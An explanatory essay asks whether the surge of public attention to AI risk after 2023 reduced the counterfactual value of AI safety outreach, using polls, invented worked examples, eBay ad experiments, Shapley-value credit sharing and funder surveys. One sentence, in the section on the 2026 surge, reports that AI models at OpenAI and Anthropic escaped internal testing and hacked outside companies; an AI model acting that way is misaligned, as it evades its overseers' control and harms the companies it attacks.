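# Did mainstream attention to AI risk after 2023 reduce the counterfactual value of outreach?

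## What is outreach about AI risk, and what changed in 2023?

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction. The people who work full time in research, policy or support roles to reduce this risk make up a young field, usually called AI safety. Researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend and to detect when they do not. Policy staff work on laws, standards and agreements between states. Outreach is deliberate effort to bring people into this field or inform them about the risk.

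*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025. The non-profit attributes some of that growth to public interest in AI and much of it to active recruitment and training, though it is itself a recruiter. For most of that period, people whom outreach didn't reach had few other ways to hear about AI risk. In 2023 the subject reached front pages and heads of government began discussing it, raising the question of whether outreach still added as much.

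### Kinds of outreach

Student groups are probably the most familiar kind of outreach. A few students at a university read papers together, invite speakers and talk to classmates who might be interested. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is one such group. 80,000 Hours thinks a good group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but warns that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Kairos, which supports student groups, trains and mentors their organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship.

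Courses teach the basics of AI safety to people who are already curious about it. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, has a staff of seven and also helps its students look for work. Longer talent programmes go beyond the basics. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms.

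Career advisers speak to people individually. An adviser at 80,000 Hours might talk to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in one day. Outreach also happens at events, such as workshops run by the research organisation FAR.AI, and in shared offices, such as Constellation and LISA, where newcomers meet people who might hire them.

Books, podcasts and videos reach far more people, but in much less depth. 80,000 Hours has a podcast and a video channel, AI in Context. It also counts *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, among the projects that often first introduce people to the subject. The Frame Fellowship, a more recent addition, is an eight-week programme for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, the fellowship's co-founder Akshyae Singh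 says the public's response to the field is mostly "Who are you guys?"

People in the field often use a broader term, field-building, for recruiting, training, connecting and funding people. It includes mentoring and grants even when they don't introduce anyone new to AI risk. News coverage can replace some of these activities far more easily than others. It can replace a video that introduces people to the risk, but not a mentor or grantmaker who reviews their research proposals.

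### The route into the field before 2023

In the late 2010s, people typically first learned about AI risk from a book, a long blog post or a friend. The book was often *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people might be impossible to control. The blog post was often on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem. The friend was often involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. According to Transformer, effective altruism supplied a lot of the talent and money for early AI safety research, and outsiders still find the two hard to tell apart.

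From there the steps were fairly regular. A student who had read the book would join a reading group or an online course, perhaps book a call with a career adviser, and go to a conference to meet people who did the work. Students interested in research took machine learning classes and applied for research fellowships, while those interested in policy studied economics or politics, volunteered on campaigns and applied to programmes that place people in government or think tanks. This sometimes led to a job or a small grant. Many of the institutions involved were new and improvised. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project that Stanford students ran.

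This outreach was narrow, partly by choice. According to Transformer, the field deliberately kept the public out because its leading figures feared that wide attention would set off a race to build the machines they worried about. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's book, the field's greatest success with general readers until then, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

This narrowness affected how much outreach was worth at the time. A computer science student with the right skills and a concern about AI risk could easily have finished her degree without learning that anyone would pay her to work on it, if she had no contact with effective altruism, no interest in long blog posts and no group on campus.

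### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of an activity is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose Anna drives a friend to catch a train. If a bus would have got the friend there in time, the lift only saves her the fare and some bother. If no bus is running, she would have missed the train without the lift. The drive is the same in both cases, so Anna can't tell from the drive alone which case she is in.

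The organiser of a student group is in much the same position. She may well credit the group with the career of an undergraduate who came to a talk, stayed for the reading group and now works in a laboratory. How much credit the group deserves depends on whether the undergraduate would have found the field some other way, and how much later. Bringing someone into the field two years earlier has some value even if they would certainly have entered it eventually.

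80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to BlueDot, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That is still a lot for a staff of seven, but the 10% is an assumption that nobody has measured. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own estimate that just over a thousand people worked in the entire field in 2025. Either the field has grown a great deal since then, or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job.

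If publicity leads more people to enter the field on their own, BlueDot can claim credit for a smaller share of those careers, though publicity might also raise that share in less obvious ways. Estimating either effect requires knowing how much publicity there was and when it occurred.

### 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The product let millions of people see for themselves what a language model could do, which made later warnings about AI risk easier to believe.

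The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had worked on AI risk since the mid-2010s, issued the first big warning on 22 March 2023. In an open letter, it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern machine learning. A week later TIME ran an article in which Yudkowsky wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

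Transformer describes one reader of that article, John Sherman, who had spent decades making television and video in Baltimore and, by his own account, had known nothing about AI. He came across the TIME piece by chance and now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people. It is hard to imagine a student group or course reaching him. But the article was itself outreach, written by one of the field's founders in a magazine with a very large readership.

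In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, known as the "godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, left Google. He left specifically to speak freely about risk, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He had thought general AI was decades away and now thought it was closer. Bengio publicly changed his mind in a similar way over the same months, in essays and then in testimony to the US Senate. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

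The last landmark of 2023 was a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models.

So the publicity of 2023 had several sources. Groups already in the field organised the pause letter and the extinction statement. A company launched ChatGPT, a government held the summit, and Hinton and Bengio spoke for themselves, with a standing that nobody already in the field could match. Some of the mainstream attention was itself outreach, the most successful the field had done, so it can't be treated simply as an outside force that made outreach redundant. It is unclear how much another course or campus talk adds after that publicity.

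In mid-2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, warned that the campaign to draw attention to AI risk might have succeeded too early. He thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty. In that case, he argued, the public would hear a lot about extinction but see mostly benefits and smaller harms, and by 2028 the alarm would seem slightly silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would feel foolish just as the real danger was approaching and their support mattered most. He advised his colleagues to be frank about the uncertain timing, to make peace with researchers working on AI's present harms, and not to assume that everyone now agreed with them, since most AI researchers probably still did not.

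The best reply at the time was that AI would keep doing impressive things whether or not it became dangerous soon, so few people would later see the warnings about AI risk as a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself called this a strong counterargument. Others doubted it, because a technology that mostly helps people comes to look harmless. 2028 is still ahead, but so far the reply has held up better than the warning it answered, although for a year or so it did not look that way.

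### A lull, and then a much larger wave

Attention to AI risk fell in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned that May and wrote publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left the same month. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, but much of the public saw the departures as boardroom drama. The field's gains in government also proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, lists among them President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration rescinded, and the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was by then set to weaken and delay.

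Around 2025, parts of the field that had been reluctant to address the public began to do so. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In September 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares went on tour with it. *AI 2027* had come out that spring, and popular videos about it soon followed. A handful of activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Protests stayed small, and one in San Francisco in March 2026, where Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

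In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies, and people across the United States protested against data centres. That summer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention in the following days, which the heads of the leading AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk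 "scary as hell". Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time he gave the interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said in the interview that he had left before any of his equity vested.

Views on a social network are a weak measure, since they show little more than that a post appeared on a screen. Even so, Coxon's post got roughly nineteen times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was more senior and said much the same thing. As recently as February 2026, Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that the world was in peril, which got about a million views in two days.

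Lichtenberg offers two compatible explanations for why this post spread. First, the audience was already angry. Opinion on data centres had turned from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates. Second, the post may have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief gains credibility because people keep hearing it from one another. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon. It does suggest some caution about what the audience took in. A person who shared the post because of her electricity bill now knows that somebody at an AI company fears extinction, but she may not know that there is a field working on the problem or that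 people in it might want her help.

The field's organisations still thought they had work to do. By 13 October, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had reported on a campaign called Team Human and a new introductory course on AI safety.

### What the polls show

Headlines and view counts measure what people could have seen. Their opinions are harder to track because most surveys on AI are snapshots and few pollsters have asked the same question for years, as Our World in Data points out. The most useful series covering the years before and after 2023 comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Every year since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were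 more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 |

Among all adults, concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has barely changed since. Among young adults, the group from which student organisers recruit, concern slipped a little in 2024 but has climbed steeply since. It is now 13 points higher than in 2023, a rise as large as the one between 2022 and 2023. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, came before Coxon's resignation.

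The question is about daily life, though, which includes jobs. In the same 2026 survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. People can worry about their job prospects without having heard of AI safety, and the Pew series cannot separate them from people who have heard of it.

Survey questions about extinction are more relevant, but their results are less clear. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, found that 46% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults again on 20 November, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, 43% were concerned. A year later, the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults with almost identical wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How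 Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The first drop is about the size of sampling error. The second is larger than chance would easily produce, though differences in how the surveys drew their samples might explain part of it. The first survey took place twelve days after the pause letter, so this series covers the later lull but misses any earlier rise in concern.

Alarm about AI did not grow steadily before 2026, and the later change was concentrated among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If publicity during those three years raised concern, it did so only among liberals.

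Such figures may also overstate how much people care, because a question about human extinction invites them to say they are concerned, and saying so commits them to nothing. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top issue. These voters have in some sense heard the message, but they are a long way from changing careers over it.

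That poll predates the September surge, and later surveys have found higher numbers using differently worded questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. It is much easier to agree that you are concerned about a "potential threat" than about the end of the human race, so comparing this figure with the 36% of late 2024 doesn't show that alarm had doubled. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

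In the latest national poll, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's post (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll did not cover extinction. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter that the pace was about right, and 8% that it was too slow. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said too quickly, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

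## How could publicity lower the value of outreach, and how could it raise it?

Many more Americans worry about AI than did in 2022, but few people who worry about AI are close to taking a job in AI safety. Publicity could lead some people to take such jobs without any outreach, which would lower the value of outreach. It could also interest others just enough for outreach to persuade them, which would raise its value. Both effects can occur at once, and a little algebra helps to separate them.

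### What outreach adds

Take a student whom a campus group might reach. Let q0 be the chance that she enters the field without outreach, and q1 the chance that she enters with it. Let v0 be the value of her work if she enters without outreach, and v1 its value if she enters with it. The field can expect q0·v0 from her if the group never meets her and q1·v1 if it does. Outreach adds the difference:

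q1·v1 − q0·v0 = (q1 − q0)·v0 + q1·(v1 − v0)

(The right-hand side just adds q1·v0 and takes it away again.)

The recruitment effect, (q1 − q0)·v0, is the rise in her chance of entering times what her work would be worth without guidance. The steering effect, q1·(v1 − v0), is her chance of entering with outreach times the increase in her work's value. Outreach can steer people it didn't recruit by helping them choose a better problem or start sooner.

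Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, seems to be an example of this. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) quotes him as saying that he would probably have found his way into the work eventually, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone like him has a 90% chance of entering the field unaided and would then do three useful years of work, for an expected 2.7 years. With help, he is certain to enter and does five. Outreach then adds 2.3 years, of which 0.3 come from recruitment and 2 from steering.

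For a group of people, q0 and q1 become shares, and q0 is the group's baseline entry rate. The values become averages, so the steering term can be negative even when nobody's work gets worse. Suppose 10 people would have entered anyway, each doing work worth 1, and outreach adds 20 whose work is worth 0.7 each. The average drops from 1 to 0.8, so the steering term is −6, though the total of 14 is still correct. The two terms separate recruitment from steering only when the recruits' work is worth about as much as that of the people who would have entered anyway.

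Entrants to the field may not contribute equally. 80,000 Hours thinks talent in the field is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce far more than their peers. A programme that recruits one such person could easily add more than a programme that recruits ten others, so a count of entrants is a crude measure of the value of outreach.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose outreach reaches 1,000 people. Before the publicity, 1% would enter the field unaided and 3% would enter with outreach. Publicity then raises the unaided share to 4%. The table shows the results if outreach still adds two percentage points and if it adds only one. The last row assumes that each person's work is worth 1 without outreach and 1.2 with it.

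| Per 1,000 people reached | Before publicity (1% → 3%) | After, same lift (4% → 6%) | After, smaller lift (4% → 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants without outreach | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Entrants with outreach | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Extra entrants | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of entrants who needed outreach | two thirds | one third | one fifth |
| Total value added, with steering | 26 | 32 | 20 |

If an organiser asked her group's entrants whether they would have come anyway, a third would say yes before the publicity. If outreach still adds two percentage points, two thirds would say yes afterwards. She might well conclude that her group had become half as useful, but that would be wrong, because it adds 20 people in both cases. The share who needed outreach falls only because the group now also has 30 more members who would have come anyway, and they don't reduce the 20.

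The number of extra entrants can also fall, from 20 to 10 if outreach adds only one percentage point after the publicity. Steering makes up part of the loss because there are now 50 entrants to steer instead of 30, so the total drops only from 26 to 20. Outreach would break even at 5.5%, where 15 extra entrants and 11 units of steering again make 26. In this example, outreach could therefore lose a quarter of its recruits without losing any value, provided that programmes really improve people's work by a fifth and there is useful work for the extra entrants to do.

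If outreach is worth less than it was in 2022, publicity isn't necessarily the reason, because other changes since 2023 affect the same quantities. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. If so, v0 and v1 have both fallen for would-be researchers, regardless of publicity. Bergal is less worried about time running out. When another commenter asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work, she answered that she has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

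### Substitution

Students who turn up to a talk on AI risk are already curious, and curious people also follow up headlines. So the first people publicity brings in without outreach are likely to be those outreach used to recruit most easily. Organisers would then be left with people who either need no persuading or are hard to persuade.

Publicity can also make a subject respectable, which outreach once had to do one person at a time. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics until recently dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, put it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety research is now gaining ground as the idea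 of transformative AI becomes more mainstream. A doctoral student whose supervisor takes the subject seriously can pick a safety topic in her own department and may never need a reading group or a career adviser.

Advertising experiments show how strong this kind of substitution can be. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) studied the ads that eBay paid search engines to show. Many people who clicked on these ads would have gone to eBay anyway, so crediting the ads with all their purchases made the ads look more profitable than they were. The experimenters switched ads off in some places, left them running in others and compared sales. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Ads shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because those people could click on the free link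 instead. Ads on other searches increased purchases by new and infrequent customers but had little effect on frequent customers, who accounted for most of the cost.

When a course counts how many of its graduates work in AI safety, it includes some who would have entered the field anyway, just as an advertiser's click count includes people who would have bought anyway. The count doesn't show how many of them there are. If publicity has made more people familiar with the field, more of a course's students will resemble eBay's frequent customers, and the count will overstate the course's effect more than it used to.

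The comparison is weaker in other respects. An eBay regular knows where to go and is one click away, while a newspaper reader who has heard of the danger may still not know that the field exists. Max Nadeau, who now helps to fund technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, so a headline would have told him what he already believed. But he had no idea that anyone was working on the problem until he met people at college who were, according to a summary of his story that the AI model Claude wrote for Bergal's post.

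The experiments also measured purchases over a short period, while a career change can take years and several encounters. A good course may improve what its students go on to do, whereas an ad doesn't improve what the customer buys. The eBay results are a reason for caution about the recruitment effect but are irrelevant to steering.

### Complementarity

On the other hand, publicity could make outreach more persuasive. 80,000 Hours argues that people making the case for working on AI risk no longer start from scratch, because so many people already worry about AI. It relies on surveys in which people are more worried than excited. It admits that these surveys seldom cover catastrophe, but thinks broadly uneasy people will be open to the idea that AI could cause one. That seems reasonable but is a guess, and some of the unease is about jobs and electricity bills.

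An argument that fails to persuade someone at one time can succeed later, as happened with Dylan Matthews. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to an effective altruism conference where Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares and Elon Musk discussed AI risk on the main panel. He left worried that a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people, and he published an article saying so. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had dismissed the risk partly because so few mainstream computer scientists and institutions took it seriously, and he assumed there would be big joint statements if it were real. Such statements have appeared since 2023, and a recruiter can now point to them when meeting someone with the same doubts.

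Publicity can substitute for outreach with some people and complement it with others. Suppose everyone needs two pushes to enter the field. Maria has already had one from a friend. Before the publicity, a campus talk would have been her second push and she would have entered. Now a newspaper article reaches her first, so she enters without the talk. Tom has had no pushes. Before the publicity, the talk would have been his first, which would not have been enough. Now he has already read the article, so the talk is his second push and he enters. Whether the talk has lost or gained value overall depends on how many people like each of them are in the audience. An organiser who keeps inviting friends of current members will mostly get people like Maria.

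Publicity can also push people away. In the LessWrong discussion *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, one contributor describes people who are sick of AI because their managers never stop talking about it. If you tell them that AI is improving fast, they immediately react badly because you sound like a deluded boss. They also fear that AI will take their jobs. The contributor thinks, probably rightly, that these beliefs don't fit together very well, but a recruiter has to deal with them anyway. For such people, publicity may have lowered q1, and perhaps q0 too.

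Publicity also changes how much harm outreach can do. Bergal argues that further outreach can hardly speed up AI development, which was the old fear about wide attention, because so much interest and money now flow into AI for other reasons. Some newcomers do end up in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. A commenter on her post who works with MATS's career data said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. He also guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers, though he thought ten was not unreasonable, and either figure would mean that the programme does far more good than harm.

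On the other hand, clumsy outreach can now do more harm. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad first impression can put people off, and that the most capable are perhaps the easiest to lose because they have high standards and good alternatives. In the worked example, an awful campaign could have driven away at most 10 entrants per 1,000 people before the publicity, since only 10 would have entered unaided. Afterwards it could drive away 40. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one poor introduction, but notes that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

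The steering effect could also grow because publicity attracts governments and journalists as well as students. *Let’s set new AI safety actors up for success* argues that the existing community should build relationships with these powerful newcomers while it can still influence what they do.

### The cost of reaching people

An organiser has a budget, so she also needs to know what it costs to reach each person. Suppose that reaching 1,000 people used to cost $20,000 and produced 20 extra entrants, or $1,000 for each. If publicity halves the extra entrants to 10 but cuts the cost to $8,000, each extra entrant now costs $800. Outreach has become less effective per person and more effective per dollar. (These numbers are invented too.)

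Publicity might lower the cost of outreach because people who have heard of a subject come to events without much prompting and share videos about it. In 2025, 80,000 Hours started making long videos about AI risk and expected the first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. According to its *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), the video got 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing, at a cost of 11 cents per hour of engagement, including staff time. The second got 2.7 million views and about 419,000 hours, at 39 cents per hour.

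If an hour of engagement is roughly an hour of viewing, each video cost about $160,000. That is very cheap for the size of the audience, but the average view lasted only a little over nine minutes. To match the hypothetical price of $1,000 per extra entrant, the first video would need to bring in about 150 people who would not otherwise have entered the field, or one for every 58,000 views. That seems a modest requirement, but an effect that small would not be visible in viewing figures.

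The figures also don't show how much of the success came from public interest in AI. The same team made both videos in the same year, and the second got less than a third as many views as the first, so a lot must depend on the video itself. Publicity could even raise costs in the long run, because every news outlet and YouTube channel that covers AI risk competes for the same viewers.

### Who gets the credit for the publicity?

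Some of the publicity came from the field itself, since groups in it organised the open letters of 2023. A student might read the extinction statement, look up the organisation behind it, join a campus group a year later and end up in a safety job. She would have found the field without the campus group, so the group gets no credit for recruiting her. More effective public campaigns by the field therefore make its courses and student groups appear less useful.

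*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes the general problem that when several people contribute to a result, their counterfactual credits can add up to more or less than the whole. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each gets zero counterfactual credit, even though both invented it.

The same thing happens in the worked example. With neither publicity nor outreach, 10 people enter the field. With outreach alone 30 enter, and with publicity alone 40. If 50 enter with both, the two causes together add 40 people. Without outreach the field would lose 10 people, and without publicity it would lose 20, so the credits add up to only 30. The other 10 are people whom either cause would have brought in by itself. If the two causes reinforced each other and 70 people entered, the credits would instead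 be too large. They would be 30 for outreach and 40 for publicity, a total of 70, although the two causes together added only 60 people.

Sempere recommends sharing credit by the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. For example, outreach alone might bring in 20 people, publicity alone 30, and both together 40. Outreach adds 20 if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second, so it gets credit for 15. Publicity adds 30 or 20, so it gets credit for 25, and the two shares add up to the total of 40.

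The answer, though, depends on how you count contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that raise the number of vaccinations a government delivers. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. The publicity of 2023 came from non-profits, a company, a government and a few famous scientists, and it isn't obvious how many contributors to count them as.

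How to divide the credit matters a great deal for judging the field's record, but very little for deciding whether to run another course. A funder who is deciding whether to run the campus group next year should expect 10 extra entrants from it. The figure of 15 doesn't help her decide, because the publicity will be there whatever she does. Sempere would disagree. He describes two donors, each with $1,000, who can either fund one project together that does 15 units of good or fund separate projects that do 10 units each. If each considers only counterfactual impact, both prefer the joint project, since each can then claim all 15 units, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. That is a good argument for planning together while the choices are still open, as they are for a funder dividing next year's money between public campaigns and student groups, but the letters of 2023 have already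 been published and nobody can change that choice now.

Anyone who claims credit for the publicity may also have to accept some blame. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if those companies count, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She suspects that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. She is right that the counting should be consistent, but it is much harder to tell whether the total is positive. She also has a stake in the answer, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to build fields like this one.

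### Would it all have happened anyway?

Some sceptics think outreach deserves little credit or blame because things would have gone much the same without it. One of them, commenting on Matthews's article, pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before anyone was recruiting for AI safety. The Pope and the United Nations might have said the same things about AI anyway once language models became good enough. Companies also have commercial reasons to research how their models work and how to make them reliable, because customers don't want a black box. The commenter admitted to knowing little about what the field does.

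The point about films is weak, since Matthews had presumably heard of *The Terminator* in 2015 and still dismissed the risk. The point about language models is stronger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds as they watched the technology improve, without needing outreach such as a reading group. They would probably have spoken up even if no AI safety organisation had existed, though somebody still had to write the extinction statement and get the heads of three rival companies to sign it.

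These objections also affect the value of outreach differently. If the publicity would have come anyway, the field's campaigners deserve less credit for it, but the next course is worth as much as before. If companies would have done the safety research anyway, each extra entrant adds less than it seems. But that would have been equally true in 2019, so it isn't evidence that publicity changed anything. One reply in the same discussion was that doing the work earlier is valuable even if someone would eventually have done it.

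*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines the opposite outcome, in a world where Yudkowsky never influenced anyone and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. AI starts more slowly and spreads through the back offices of large companies as dull, profitable infrastructure. No one discusses catastrophe, because no one thinks of the software as intelligent. When companies discover how much they gain from bigger models, progress becomes faster than it was in reality, and by the time safety seems urgent it is probably too late. The essay states that this is a story, not evidence. The sceptic's version, in which the Pope gives the same warning without a movement behind him, is also a story.

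## How much did outreach matter before the publicity?

To tell whether outreach has lost value since 2023, you need to know how valuable it was before, and nobody seems to have run an experiment to measure that. For example, an organiser with more applicants than places in a reading group could have assigned the places by lottery, then checked what all the applicants were doing five years later. The evidence from those years comes from what people in the field told a funder about how they got there, and from what a few organisations concluded about their own members and students.

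### Two surveys by the field's largest funder

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 to find out whether its grants for recruiting and training people had made a difference. For the first survey, it asked well-connected advisers to suggest people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Many of these people worked, or planned to work, on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of the effective altruism movement. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. Of these, 217 replied, although the form probably took about three hours.

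The form asked respondents what had most increased the good they could expect to do, beyond the "default outcome" for people like them. Open Philanthropy suggested that they think of siblings or classmates with similar abilities and a similar start in life. Respondents wrote down everything that came to mind, from a childhood hobby to a conversation, and then picked the four most important items.

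The comparison with siblings and classmates was an attempt to estimate counterfactuals, and was described on the form as crude. A girl who worries about AI at 15 already differs from her brother, so if she joins a reading group at 19 and he becomes an accountant, the group doesn't explain the whole difference. A later, better question was whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing. But none of the four measures of impact that Open Philanthropy published from the survey uses the answers.

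Respondents listed 867 top influences. Between 45% and 50% clearly had to do with effective altruism or related ideas, and the rest included supportive families, "inherent altruism" and "my mom". So even though the funder and its advisers had picked the respondents, about half of the top influences they listed were things a funder could not pay for. Eli Rose, who wrote up the survey, thinks most of the influences took effect between 2015 and 2018.

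The 2023 survey was similar but focused more on AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives results from 329 people, including staff of AI companies and of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They too named their top four influences without a list to choose from. The table shows some of their answers.

| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
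|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| An effective altruism conference | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by the philosopher Will MacAskill | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course that BlueDot later ran | 5 | 2% |

Sixty per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder was supporting. The share who would credit outreach of any kind may be higher, since a book can count as outreach even if no grant paid for it. MATS and the online course did badly, but both were very new. Because the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, they are a useful record of the period before the publicity but a poor guide to 2026. Bergal warns against treating them as up to date.

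### What the 60% leaves open

80,000 Hours cites this result to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without active field-building. The view is plausible, but the survey supports it less than it appears to.

Someone in AI safety can have had several influences, any one of which would have been enough to bring them into the field. In the 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents described coming across two strands of these ideas independently, for example through LessWrong and through GiveWell, which recommends charities. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this, so Rose guesses that the real number is much higher. For these people, removing one of the two influences would have changed less than their answers suggest.

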